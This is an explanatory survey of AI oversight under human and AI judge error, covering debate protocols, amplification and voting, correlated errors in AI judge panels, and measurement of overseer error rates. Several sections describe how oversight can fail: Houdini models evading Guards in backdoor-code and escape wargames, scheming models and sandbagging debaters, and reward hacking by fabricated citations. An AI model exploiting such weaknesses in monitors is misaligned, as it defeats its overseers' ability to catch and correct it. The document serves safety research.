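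In the new protocol, Bob gives a probability that each claim is true. Alice picks a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and earns a reward in proportion to Bob's error. If one claim in 100 is false and nobody can tell which, Bob gives each a probability of 99%, and Alice gains almost nothing by disputing any of them.

Bob can also defeat some correct arguments this way, by casting a little doubt on many claims at once. An honest Alice therefore needs an argument that is *stable*. If each claim's answer has at most a 1% chance of changing, the conclusion should have at most a ρ% chance of changing, for some small ρ. If the conclusion depends on what most studies find, and two-thirds of them support it, ρ is 4, because it would take errors in a quarter of the supporting studies to overturn the majority. If the conclusion needs all of 100 claims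 to be true, ρ is 100. (A revision of July 2026 corrected an error in the original definition of stability.)

Under these and other assumptions, debaters answer all but a small fraction of questions correctly once they have learned to play near their best. The guarantee holds on average over the questions used in training, and it takes the judge's answers as correct.

Stability would still limit the effect of a judge's random errors. If an argument had three levels with a ρ of 4 at each, and the judge had a 0.1% chance of error on each question at the bottom, the conclusion would be wrong at most 6.4% of the time. But this bound assumes that the chance of error is small on every question, so it doesn't cover systematic errors, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave to future work.

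### Letting Bob overwrite the judge

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a way to fill this gap. A debate is a shortcut for a much longer procedure in which people answer every question that bears on the conclusion. If people are systematically wrong about some of these questions, that procedure has to reach its conclusion through the other questions. Irving thinks this is a demanding requirement, so he suggests starting instead from a procedure that would be safe if people made no systematic errors, and changing the debate to make up for the errors they do make.

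He assumes that people are wrong about at most a fraction ε of the questions in some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones. The debate then has an extra rule:

1. Bob chooses a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of μ.
2. Whenever the debate needs the judge's answer to a question in that set, Bob can replace it with any answer he likes.

If Alice's case for a false claim depends on the judge's mistakes, Bob can choose those questions and correct the answers. But Alice's case for a true claim must also hold up no matter how Bob answers the questions he chooses. Irving claims that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that is robust to errors on a fraction ε of questions.

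Suppose a claim holds if most of 300 studies support it, 200 of them do, and μ consists of the 300 judgements about those studies. If ε is 1%, Bob can overwrite three judgements, but he needs to change 50 to break the majority, so Alice wins. If the claim instead depends on a proof with 300 necessary steps, Bob needs to overwrite only one, so Alice loses even if the proof is correct. The rule therefore suits conclusions supported by a lot of overlapping evidence and rules out many others.

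The protocol is also hard to run, because Bob's set is far too large to write down. Irving's solution is to save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, once the question is known. Whenever the debate needs a judgement, Cliff decides whether the question belongs to the set, and the protocol then resets him so that his decisions don't depend on one another. Testing Cliff on random questions from μ shows whether he puts too many in the set. But Cliff must work out in advance which of the judge's answers to reject, which could be very hard. Irving isn't sure how to build up the set during the debate, since different branches of an argument can depend on the same question. He is also unsure how much of the result would hold for debaters with limited computing power.

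### The choice of distribution

Irving points out that his assumption means little until someone specifies μ. It could be the natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive. But trained debaters might concentrate on strange questions that make up only 1% of that distribution. Those questions would then be 100 times as common, which is enough to raise a 1% error rate to 100%.

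The other option is the induced distribution, which is the distribution of questions the judge receives from trained debaters. Developers can observe it by running the debaters, whereas they may not know the natural distribution. But a low error rate on the induced distribution is still an assumption, and developers would have to recheck it whenever further training changed those questions. Irving doesn't settle on either option.

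In a comment on the proposal, the computer engineer Wei Dai raised an objection that also depends on μ. He imagined replacing the human judge with a *halting oracle*, a hypothetical device that correctly determines whether any given program will eventually stop. The debate is about whether one particular program stops, and μ gives equal weight to all programs. Only a tiny fraction of programs have answers that bear on this question, so Bob can overwrite all of those answers. Alice therefore loses unless she can settle the question without the oracle, even though the oracle never makes a mistake.

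The same thing could happen with people. If questions about drug trials make up less than 1% of what people normally answer, Bob can overwrite all 300 judgements in the earlier example. Restricting μ to the questions that matter in each debate would prevent this, but we would then have to assume that people are right about nearly all the relevant questions in every debate, which is a much stronger assumption than that they are right about 99% of questions overall.

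Dai's objection assumes that Bob chooses his set after seeing the question. Dai asked whether this was correct, and in Irving's version with Cliff it is. If Bob had to choose beforehand, he couldn't aim at one debate, but he would need to know in advance everything the judge gets wrong. Irving replied to Dai's separate question about how to set ε, but nobody in the comments has answered the halting-oracle objection.

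Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought that the theory needs a far more detailed account of human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or flattered, and manipulation can produce errors in a predictable direction. Treating the questions people get wrong as a fixed set leaves this out. A debater might be able to make the judge err on a question the judge would normally get right, just by presenting it differently.

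### What a safety case would require

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Marie Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) outline one for an AI agent that does AI research in an offline data centre. The developer would have to show that training has taught the debaters to play near their best, and that debaters who do so give wrong answers at most a small fraction of the time. The developer would also have to show that continued training keeps this fraction small during use, and that so few errors can't add up to unacceptable harm.

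To show that good play leads to few wrong answers, the developer has to assume that human judges reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions they receive in debates. Good results on an ordinary test of human accuracy wouldn't be enough, because the test's questions may differ from those that come up in debates. The sketch also uses a model to simulate the human judge, which can add errors of its own. Because training continues while the agent works, the judge has to remain reliable as the agent takes on new tasks.

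UK AISI tries to make these demands easier to meet by restricting the agent to technical questions that don't involve value judgements, where the team expects people to have less systematic bias. Regular resets of the data centre also limit how many bad actions can build on one another.

The agent's papers have to pass several debates in a row before anyone uses them. If a flawed paper had an independent 10% chance of passing each debate, its chance of passing three would be 0.1%. But a paper with a flaw that the judge always overlooks will pass all three. UK AISI doesn't think the sketch can yet support a strong argument for safety. The sketch depends on good human judgements and also on evidence that the debaters aren't holding back during training, and nobody knows how to obtain that evidence.

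### Debate under judge error in 2026

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (October 2026) proposed a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones and says which are true. Bob can then win immediately by showing that her original claim is too sensitive to errors in the smaller ones. Otherwise he picks a smaller claim at random, with probabilities that depend on how much the original claim relies on each, and the debate continues on that one.

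For example, Alice might say that 50 of 99 papers support her. One error would overturn the majority, so Bob would have to check all 50, and the protocol rejects her argument. If she says that two-thirds support her when most don't, at least a quarter of her claims of support must be false, so Bob has at least a 25% chance of picking a false one. With three levels of argument, his chance of following a false claim all the way to the judge is at least 1 in 64, so about 190 debates give a 95% chance of catching her. Checking everything could require about 970,000 judgements.

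This guarantee holds for every individual question, while the one for prover-estimator debate holds only on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can access human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. They still assume that the judge's final answer is correct.

The limit on sensitivity makes a single mistake by the judge less useful to Alice. In the example, she makes false claims about at least a quarter of the papers she counts as supporting her, and she is safe only on those the judge also gets wrong. She could still be safe if the judge is wrong about a whole topic. Because Alice decides how to break up the claim, she can look for a breakdown that keeps her false claims within that topic.

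*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) replaces the two debaters with a single model that has to prove its answer. According to Li and colleagues, one version works for computations whose result doesn't change when a small fraction of the judge's answers are wrong. This version measures errors as a share of the answers that one computation uses, so it avoids the choice between natural and induced distributions. But it requires the judge to be nearly always right within each computation, which is the strong form of Irving's assumption.

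Experiments from the same year, reported in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), test whether rhetorical strategies give one side an advantage with human judges when the correct answer is known. The paper points out that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as a flaw, and that even trained judges are prone to anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first figure they hear. Its conclusion, as its title indicates, is unfavourable to debate.

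*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) is more encouraging about AI judges, at least in mathematics. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) The judge is also instructed to reject any solution that relies on an advanced result without proving it, because a debater might cite results that don't exist and the judge might not notice.

But *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that AI judges can fail to correct their judgments where people succeed. In its debates, two models defend opposing statements over three rounds and are not allowed to concede. If a simulated judge doesn't change its mind when a person would, evidence that people judge debates well won't show that the simulated judge in UK AISI's sketch does too.

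## Combining many fallible judgements

Debate narrows a long argument to one question for the judge. Amplification instead builds a large answer out of many small ones, so an error in one of them can make the whole answer wrong.

### When every part has to be right

The question about salt and sugar depended on three replies. If an answer depends on ten replies, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, it fails 9.6% of the time. An answer that depends on ten answers of that kind fails 63% of the time, and with a third such layer the failure rate is nearly 100%.

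Redundancy can reverse this. If three independent copies of a system answer each question and the majority answer wins, the vote fails only when at least two copies are wrong. For an error rate of ε, the chance of that is

3ε² − 2ε³.

If each copy errs 1% of the time, a vote among copies is wrong 0.03% of the time, and an answer built from ten such votes is wrong 0.3% of the time. The combined answer is more reliable than the individual copies, so the next round starts with a lower error rate.

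| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten parts, no voting | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| Ten parts, three votes on each | 1% | 0.3% | 0.03% | 0.0002% |
| Ten parts, three votes on each | 5% | 7% | 13% | 39% |

In the last row, voting only slows the decline. A tenfold composition of majority votes fails at a rate of about 30ε², which is less than ε only when ε is below about 3% (the exact threshold is closer to 3.5%). Below that threshold, each round improves on the one before, but uses 30 calls instead of 10.

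John von Neumann worked out a similar result for computing machines in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956). He allowed the parts that take the vote to fail too. If a voting part errs with probability ε and each of its three inputs is wrong with probability η, its output is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

With an ε of 1%, repeated voting holds the error at about 1.03%, however long the computation runs. The error can't fall below 1%, because nothing corrects the mistakes of the last component. If ε is above one in six, voting can't hold the error down, and the chance that the output is wrong drifts towards 50%.

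A program can count votes almost perfectly, so von Neumann's floor matters little when the answers are yes or no. It matters more when something has to choose the best of three essays or plans, because that choice is another fallible judgement.

### Reliability amplification

Christiano's proposal for reliability amplification deals with this harder case. Three copies of a system discuss a question, and each proposes an action. Each copy then approves whichever proposals it finds acceptable, and the procedure picks one at random from those with the most approvals.

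If each copy has an independent 1% chance of acting as an adversary, there are three cases:

- All three copies are sound 97% of the time, and the group chooses a good action.
- Two or three are adversarial 0.03% of the time, and the group fails.
- Exactly one is adversarial 2.9% of the time, and the outcome depends on whether the two sound copies can recognise the bad proposal.

The last case decides how much the procedure helps.

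| Chance that a lone bad proposal wins | Failure rate after the vote | Failure rate of ten votes combined |
|---|---|---|
| 33% (a random choice) | 1% | 9.6% |
| 10% | 0.32% | 3.2% |
| 2% | 0.09% | 0.9% |
| 0% | 0.03% | 0.3% |

Christiano regarded the last row as the best case and expected the real improvement to be a constant factor. If a bad proposal has a 10% chance of winning, that factor is about three, which isn't enough to offset a tenfold composition. The procedure can be repeated with groups in place of single copies. If groups recognise bad proposals as well as single copies do, nine copies bring the failure rate to 0.1%, just enough to offset the composition, and 27 copies bring it to 0.03%.

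Christiano's first condition is recognising good proposals better than chance. The copies must also be able to agree on one of many right answers. He imagined a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each copy picks an answer at random. If the copies with good answers can't agree among themselves, nothing distinguishes the bad answer from the rest, and no procedure can bring the failure rate below 1%.

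Agreement is harder still when a task takes many steps. Three sound copies might each propose a first move from a different plan. Once the group picks a move, only the copy that proposed it can continue the plan, so the others can't take over if that copy later fails. The copies therefore need to develop a plan that all of them can carry out. Christiano thought it would also be enough for any two copies to share a plan, if the third could arbitrate.

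The copies must also be about equally capable. In a discussion between two people and a malicious superintelligence, the superintelligence would probably get the outcome it wanted. Even if the people always rejected its proposal, it could steer them towards whichever of their own two proposals had a flaw they hadn't noticed.

Deliberation also takes time that each copy could have spent on the question itself, so the procedure gives up some capability for reliability. Suppose that one step of capability amplification raises capability by Δ′ and multiplies the failure rate by R′, while one step of reliability amplification lowers capability by Δ and divides the failure rate by R. Both can improve together if

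Δ′ ÷ log R′ > Δ ÷ log R.

The logarithms convert the two factors into a number of steps. A tenfold composition makes R′ equal to 10. If R is 3.1, it takes about two reliability steps to bring the failure rate back down, so each step must lose less than half the capability that the composition gained. Christiano found it quite plausible, but not certain, that some procedure would satisfy the inequality. He gave no scale for measuring capability, so nobody can yet check the inequality for a real system.

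### Inputs on which every copy fails

All this assumes that each copy has a small chance of failure on every question. If the 1% error rate instead comes from one question in a hundred that every copy gets wrong, a majority vote fails on that question too, and the error rate stays at 1%. Voting increases the error rate on questions that copies usually get wrong. If each copy has an independent 90% chance of failing, a majority of three fails 97% of the time.

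Christiano treated this as a separate problem, *security amplification*. He compared a person who has a one-in-a-million chance each day of a destructive urge with a person persuaded by a clever argument to sabotage the work. A group of copies can outvote a member with a rare urge, but the clever argument, an example of what he called an attack, would persuade every copy that was shown it.

His proposed defence is to break questions up so that each copy sees only pieces too simple to contain an attack. If the simplest attack on a single copy has complexity k, and the group can split every question into pieces simpler than k, each piece is safe. An attack on the group then has to be more complicated than an attack on one copy, and repeating the procedure increases the required complexity again.

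For this Christiano needed a measure of complexity. He imagined a person making up questions at random, by every harmless method they could think of, and counted a question as complex if it would rarely come up. The pieces of a question tend to be simpler than the question itself, because many different questions can lead to the same piece. "When did this happen?" could be part of a question about the causes of the Great Depression or about the consequences of the Spanish flu. He was sure this wasn't the right definition and expected someone to find a better one.

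He also estimated that ten people, each reading a question every 30 seconds, could check about 2 million questions a year. With some effort to search for likely attacks, that could be equivalent to checking 100 million random questions. He felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million random questions would contain no attack on a careful overseer, but he did not feel safe assuming the same of 10³⁰.

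Splitting questions this finely loses some abilities. A person who translates French well can't explain how they do it, so if no copy may read a whole sentence, the translation gets worse. After enough rounds, the group may only be able to look words up in a dictionary. Christiano didn't know whether copies limited to simple questions could still solve hard problems together.

### Errors that copies share

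Even partly shared errors can cancel the benefit of voting. If all three copies share a tenth of their 1% error rate, they fail together 0.1% of the time, and each fails independently another 0.9% of the time. The majority vote then fails 0.12% of the time, and an answer built from ten votes fails 1.2% of the time, which is worse than the original 1%, so the loop no longer reduces errors. If the shared portion stays at a tenth, the failure rate rises to 1.6% in the next round and 2.2% in the one after.

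Adding copies doesn't help much. Even with unlimited copies, the shared 0.1% error rate would remain, and an answer that depends on ten parts with that error rate would be wrong about 1% of the time, the same rate as at the start of the loop. In general, if an answer depends on n parts, voting can keep the error rate from growing only when copies share less than about 1/n of their errors.

If three copies of a single trained model each give their most probable answer, they all give the same answer and a vote changes nothing. If they sample their answers, a vote can remove errors due to sampling, but not a wrong answer that is also the model's most probable one.

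The same problem arises in safety-critical software. Some systems run several versions of a program, written by different teams, in the hope that they won't fail at the same time. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson took 27 versions of a program, written independently from one specification by programmers at two universities, and ran them on a million test inputs. The individual versions were very reliable, but several of them failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

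Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain why independently developed programs don't necessarily fail independently. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails, the input is probably a hard one and the other version is more likely to fail too. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two versions fails on 10% of those and on nothing else. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. If the failures were independent, the two would fail together on one input in a million, but they actually fail together on one in 10,000.

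Littlewood and Rushby think that engineers have drawn too negative a conclusion from such results. A failure rate of one in 10,000 is still ten times better than that of a single version. Knight and Leveson also found in their experiments that diversity can bring considerable benefits on average. But the results do rule out multiplying the two failure rates and claiming the product as the failure rate of the whole system.

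### Panels of AI judges

Developers often ask several AI models to judge the same output, on the theory that models from different companies make different mistakes. To measure how much the mistakes differ, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. He compared their answers on 1,000 items with the majority view of 100 people on each item.

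He converted the overlap between their errors into a number of *effective votes*. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, then

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The number of effective votes equals the number of judges when the average correlation between them, φ, is 0, and falls to one when φ is 1. The nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the number above 2.6.

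The majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, whereas Kohli estimates it would have been right about 94% of the time if the judges had erred independently. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Their unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with an expected 0.02% under the same assumption.

The best single judge scored 71.8%, almost as much as the panel. On two similar datasets and a test of preferences between answers, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. But a developer needs true judgements to identify the best judge. The nine judges averaged about 67.5% on the first dataset, so the panel did better than a judge picked at random would on average. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent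 judges, excluding one method that helped on some data and hurt on other data.

Hard items explain only a small part of the gap, at least if disagreement among people is a good measure of what models find hard. Kohli allowed for that disagreement when he calculated the 94%, and he attributes 7% of the gap to shared difficulty. Even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, which are more likely to have a clear right answer, the panel had only 2.67 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

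Choosing judges from different companies helped very little. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a panel with the best judge from each family had fewer effective votes than the full panel of nine. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) had already reported this pattern among 71 models answering multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

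*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports that, across 130 models, the more capable the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped, even between models from different developers. If that continues, AI judges will become less able to catch one another's errors as developers come to rely on them more.

The trend seems to hold for recent models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges which of two responses was better. Three frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Together, the three provided 1.41 effective votes, while five much weaker open models, each with two different prompts, provided about 3.5.

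A panel with more effective votes doesn't always reach better verdicts. On a sample of 400 comparisons, the three frontier judges reached 93.3% accuracy by majority vote, while a panel that added three Gemini models and five open models had 3.83 effective votes but reached only 91.5%. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. Hossain and colleagues point out that the number of effective votes describes how much a panel's average error rate varies. It doesn't predict how often the majority will be right, and it doesn't mean that two judges could replace nine.

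The average correlation can also mislead when a few judges in a panel share a blind spot, because it can go down while the majority becomes less reliable. None of the voting rules that Hossain and colleagues tested worked best both for this pattern and for errors that most of the panel shared. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to choose the rule. When they tried this on eight collections of factual claims, it selected an ordinary majority vote every time.

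*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that a majority vote can reject correct answers. At least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so they often outvoted the models that got it right.

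Shared errors affect training as well as voting. A model judging another model's answers accepts the mistakes it would have made. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially related ones, and underrated stronger models, whose correct answers they marked wrong. In *Great Models Think Alike*, a Qwen judge gave a small Qwen model 71% and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had scored 10 points higher when both answered the questions as multiple choice.

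A policy trained against a panel of judges is rewarded for convincing most of them, so the errors that matter are the ones the judges share. Agreement between judges does not reveal these errors. Even a single judge's errors can be correlated during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement in which errors on eight answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.53. By the formula for effective votes, the eight verdicts are worth about 1.7 independent ones, so errors average out more slowly than the number of answers suggests. Some of that correlation may reflect the difficulty of the question.

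### Pairing a complicated judge with a simple one

Littlewood and Rushby describe a kind of diversity that does allow probabilities to be multiplied. Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant has two protection systems, either of which can shut the reactor down. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it has no faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

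If the primary system fails with probability p and the secondary system has any fault with probability q, the probability that both fail on a given demand is at most p × q. For example, a failure rate of one in 1,000 and a 1% chance of a fault give a joint failure probability of at most one in 100,000. Hard demands don't change this bound, because whether the secondary system has a fault is settled before any demand arrives. The bound holds even if a faulty secondary system fails every time the primary one does.

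The two probabilities are still estimates, and the same misconception could make an engineer too optimistic about both. Having two systems that can each shut the reactor down may also cause more unnecessary shutdowns. Similarly, an overseer who accepts an output only if it passes two checks would accept fewer bad outputs but reject more good ones.

The method also needs a second check that is simple enough to be perfect. A program that verifies formal proofs comes close, but Gupta and Joshi note that it can confirm only that a proof establishes the statement as written, which may not capture the intended problem. No such check exists for judging an essay or a research plan.

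### Adding up a body of research

The same mistake can occur when people or AI systems weigh evidence. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI (2026), considers a plan in which AI agents do the research needed to show that their successors are safe. The agents and their human colleagues combine the results into an estimate of the risk that the next model is *scheming*, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. The researchers argue that this estimate could be far too optimistic even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

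One of their examples involves ten papers that each provide some evidence against scheming. Suppose we start with a 50% probability that the model is scheming, and each paper's results would look reassuring half the time if the model were scheming and always if it weren't. If the papers are independent, ten reassuring results lower the probability to 0.1%. If all ten depend on one assumption about how AI agents work and are right or wrong together, they count as one result and lower the probability only to 33%.

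The first figure could be badly wrong even if none of the ten papers contains an error. Reviewers who check the papers one by one could approve all of them and still approve the wrong conclusion.

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to make this problem worse. Agents that share weights, training data and a reward model will tend to share mistakes, and they can produce so many papers that nobody can trace how the papers depend on one another. Some dependencies appear only in groups of papers, not between any two. Others can arise suddenly. For example, if a new model learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at once.

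Using fewer papers would simplify the calculation, but the agent that chooses them may be wrong about which ones matter. According to Bowkis and colleagues, methods such as debate and amplification don't solve this problem either. These methods split a question into parts and assume that recombining the answers is straightforward, as it is in a deductive argument. Here the answer to each part is a probability, and the right way to combine these probabilities depends on how the parts are related.

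This argument concerns a future research programme, and nobody has measured how overconfident such an estimate would be. But the experiments on AI judges support its premise that models share errors. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing whether agents can combine dependent evidence correctly, using sets of related events whose outcomes are known. They also suggest having agents condense a large body of research into a few new results that people can check.

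### Chains of overseers

AI systems can also be combined in a chain, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls this *nested scalable oversight* and estimates how often it would work.

They treat each step as a game between a Guard, which tries to keep control, and a stronger Houdini, which tries to evade it. They rate both players on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If E_G and E_H are the two players' ratings in a particular game, the Guard wins with probability

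1 ÷ (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

The Guard has a 50% chance of winning when the two ratings are equal and a 9% chance when Houdini's is 400 points higher. The researchers measure general capability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. They then estimate how skill at each game depends on general capability. In their model, skill stays flat until a system is capable enough to play, then rises linearly, and levels off once the system plays perfectly. Skill at a simple counting game, in which models wrote programs to play against each other, roughly followed this pattern.

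They then had language models play four games meant to resemble real oversight:

| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general capability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the right answer after two models argue | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
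| Backdoor Code | An auditor spots a program with a hidden fault | Both sides improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor keeps a simulated AI from escaping | Monitors improve, the AI barely does | 9.4% |

The last column gives the chance that a whole chain succeeds when the final Houdini is 400 points above the first Guard in general capability. Every step has to succeed, so Engels and colleagues multiply the Guard's chances of success at each step and choose the number of steps that gives the highest overall chance. Adding steps makes each one easier, because the capability gap is smaller, but it also adds chances to fail.

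In one illustration, the Houdini is 500 points ahead of the Guard in general capability and 300 points ahead at the game, and skill rises point for point with capability. With a single step, the Guard wins 15% of the time. Splitting the task into two steps raises its chance at each step to 43%, which gives it an 18% chance of winning both. With three steps, its chance at each step rises to 55%, but its chance of winning all three is only 16%.

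The chain's 51.7% for debate is barely better than guessing, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. In the other three games, random play almost never wins. The estimates for all four games tend to get worse as the gap widens, although the one for debate can't fall much further.

The figures also depend on the fitted lines continuing beyond the tested models without levelling off. This matters a lot for Backdoor Code, where even the strongest Houdinis didn't win much more than half their games against the weakest Guards, so the 10.0% estimate seems to come mostly from extending the lines. Stronger Houdinis in that game won more often because more of their backdoors worked, not because they were better at hiding a working one.

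The games are simple. The models deceived because they were instructed to, and in Wargames another model narrated the story and decided whether the AI had escaped. The analysis also assumes that a Guard's win at one step provides a trusted Guard for the next, although winning a game doesn't make the Guard's opponent trustworthy.

Multiplying the chances also assumes that the steps are independent. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependencies between real steps could make errors compound or shrink. If the same conditions make every step succeed or fail together, two steps that each have a 50% chance of success will both succeed 50% of the time instead of 25%. A chain does better when failures coincide because it needs every step to succeed, whereas shared errors weaken a vote, which relies on some judges being right when others are wrong.

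## Measuring how often an overseer errs

The calculations so far have assumed a known error rate, such as 1% or 10%. A real overseer's error rate has to be measured, which requires a source of true judgements, a stated mix of questions and outputs, and separate counts of false positives and false negatives.

A developer can get both counts by rechecking some of the outputs the overseer accepted and some of those it rejected. In the first example, rechecking large samples would show that about 3.6% of the overseer's 560 accepted answers are wrong (20 answers) and about 13.6% of its 440 rejected answers are right (60 answers). There are 400 wrong answers and 600 right ones in total, so the overseer accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Cai and colleagues recheck only rejections, which takes less work but can't reveal false positives.

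Published figures often give a share of verdicts instead of an error rate. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected maths answers, of which 38.5% were correct. The checker may still reject far fewer than 38.5% of correct answers, because the share also depends on how many wrong answers it rejected.

Precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, has the same problem. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three rule-based programs that compare a model's answer with an answer key. The programs' precision was above 99%, but they rejected about 14% of right answers on average. If a policy gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, a checker that accepts 774 of the right answers and 7 of the 100 wrong ones has a precision of 99.1% but a false-positive rate of 7%.

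Rare errors also take large samples to find. An overseer that accepts 1% of wrong answers still has about a 5% chance of rejecting every wrong answer in a sample of 300.

### Where true judgements come from

The simplest way to measure an overseer's error rate is to test it on tasks with known answers. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o compare 8,000 answers with the answer keys, then checked its verdicts against those of two people on a separate sample of 1,000. Agreement was 0.93 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But answer keys contain mistakes. According to Gupta and Joshi, wrong references affect 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of human judgements of reasoning steps. If an overseer errs 1% of the time and the key is independently wrong 2% of the time, the overseer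 will appear to err about 3% of the time.

Where there is no answer key, researchers can plant errors in good work so that they know where the errors are, but these may be easier to spot than the ones a policy would make. The measured error rate also depends on how hard the researchers try to fool the overseer. In a test on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, Gupta and Joshi report that an attacker got a repair known to be wrong past the unit tests on 18.4% of sampled tasks with one attempt, and on 28.5% with repeated attempts. *Cognitive Science*, a UK AISI research agenda, warns that people who audit real AI work may see almost nothing but good work, which makes it hard to stay attentive. A test in which half the items contain errors won't reproduce this difficulty.

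A slower, more expert panel can also provide the standard for checking the overseer's judgements. The panel may be wrong, though, and any mistakes it shares with the overseer won't show up as errors. This is a particular worry when both are AI models, since their errors tend to overlap.

*Sandwiching*, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, uses an AI system that knows more than the non-experts overseeing it but less than available experts. The non-experts try to get correct answers with the system's help, which imitates overseeing an AI that knows more than anyone. Researchers can then measure how well the non-experts did by comparing their answers with the experts' answers.

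Testing non-experts imitates the oversight of more capable systems only if the non-experts don't know things the system doesn't. In a 2022 test by Bowman and colleagues, people working with a model did better than either did alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise deferred to the model, though longer conversations may also just be a sign of harder questions. If the researchers are right, the advantage of working together will shrink as models learn more of what people know.

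Error rates can even be estimated without any true judgements. Dawid and Skene showed how in 1979, for clinicians assessing the same patients. Their method assumes that raters err independently once the truth is fixed, and looks for the error rates that best explain the pattern of agreement. In a simple case, three raters answer yes-or-no questions and each has the same error rate e in both directions. Any two of them then agree at a rate of

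(1 − e)² + e².

If each pair of raters agrees on 82% of questions, the raters' error rate, e, is 10%. An e of 90% would produce the same agreement, so we also have to assume that the raters are usually right.

Now suppose all three raters are wrong together on 10% of questions and err independently 10% of the time on the rest. Each is then wrong on 19% of questions. Each pair agrees on 83.8% of questions, so the method estimates their error rate at about 9%. These raters are wrong nearly twice as often as the first three but look slightly better, because the method counts their shared errors as agreement on the truth.

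### Sensitivity and criterion

Even when the correct judgement is known in every case, an overseer's error rate depends both on how well it can tell good work from bad and on how readily it rejects work. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study perception, separates these two factors.

Imagine that an overseer gives each piece of work a suspicion score and rejects anything above a threshold. Scores for good work average 0 and scores for flawed work average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the averages, in standard deviations, is the *sensitivity*, d′, which is 2 here. The *criterion*, c, is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between the averages. A negative c means the overseer is quick to reject. If half the work is flawed, moving the threshold has these effects:

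| Threshold | Criterion c | Flawed work rejected | Good work rejected | Accuracy | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 2% | 74% | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0 | 84% | 16% | 84% | 0.68 |
| 0 | −1 | 98% | 50% | 74% | 0.48 |

The overseer can tell good work from bad equally well in every row. A developer who looked only at accuracy might replace it with a more capable model when changing its threshold would have been enough.

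To recover both quantities from measured rates, let H be the share of flawed work the overseer rejects and F the share of good work it rejects:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

The function z converts a share into standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. F is usually called the false-alarm rate, which here is the same as the false-negative rate because the "alarm" is a rejection.

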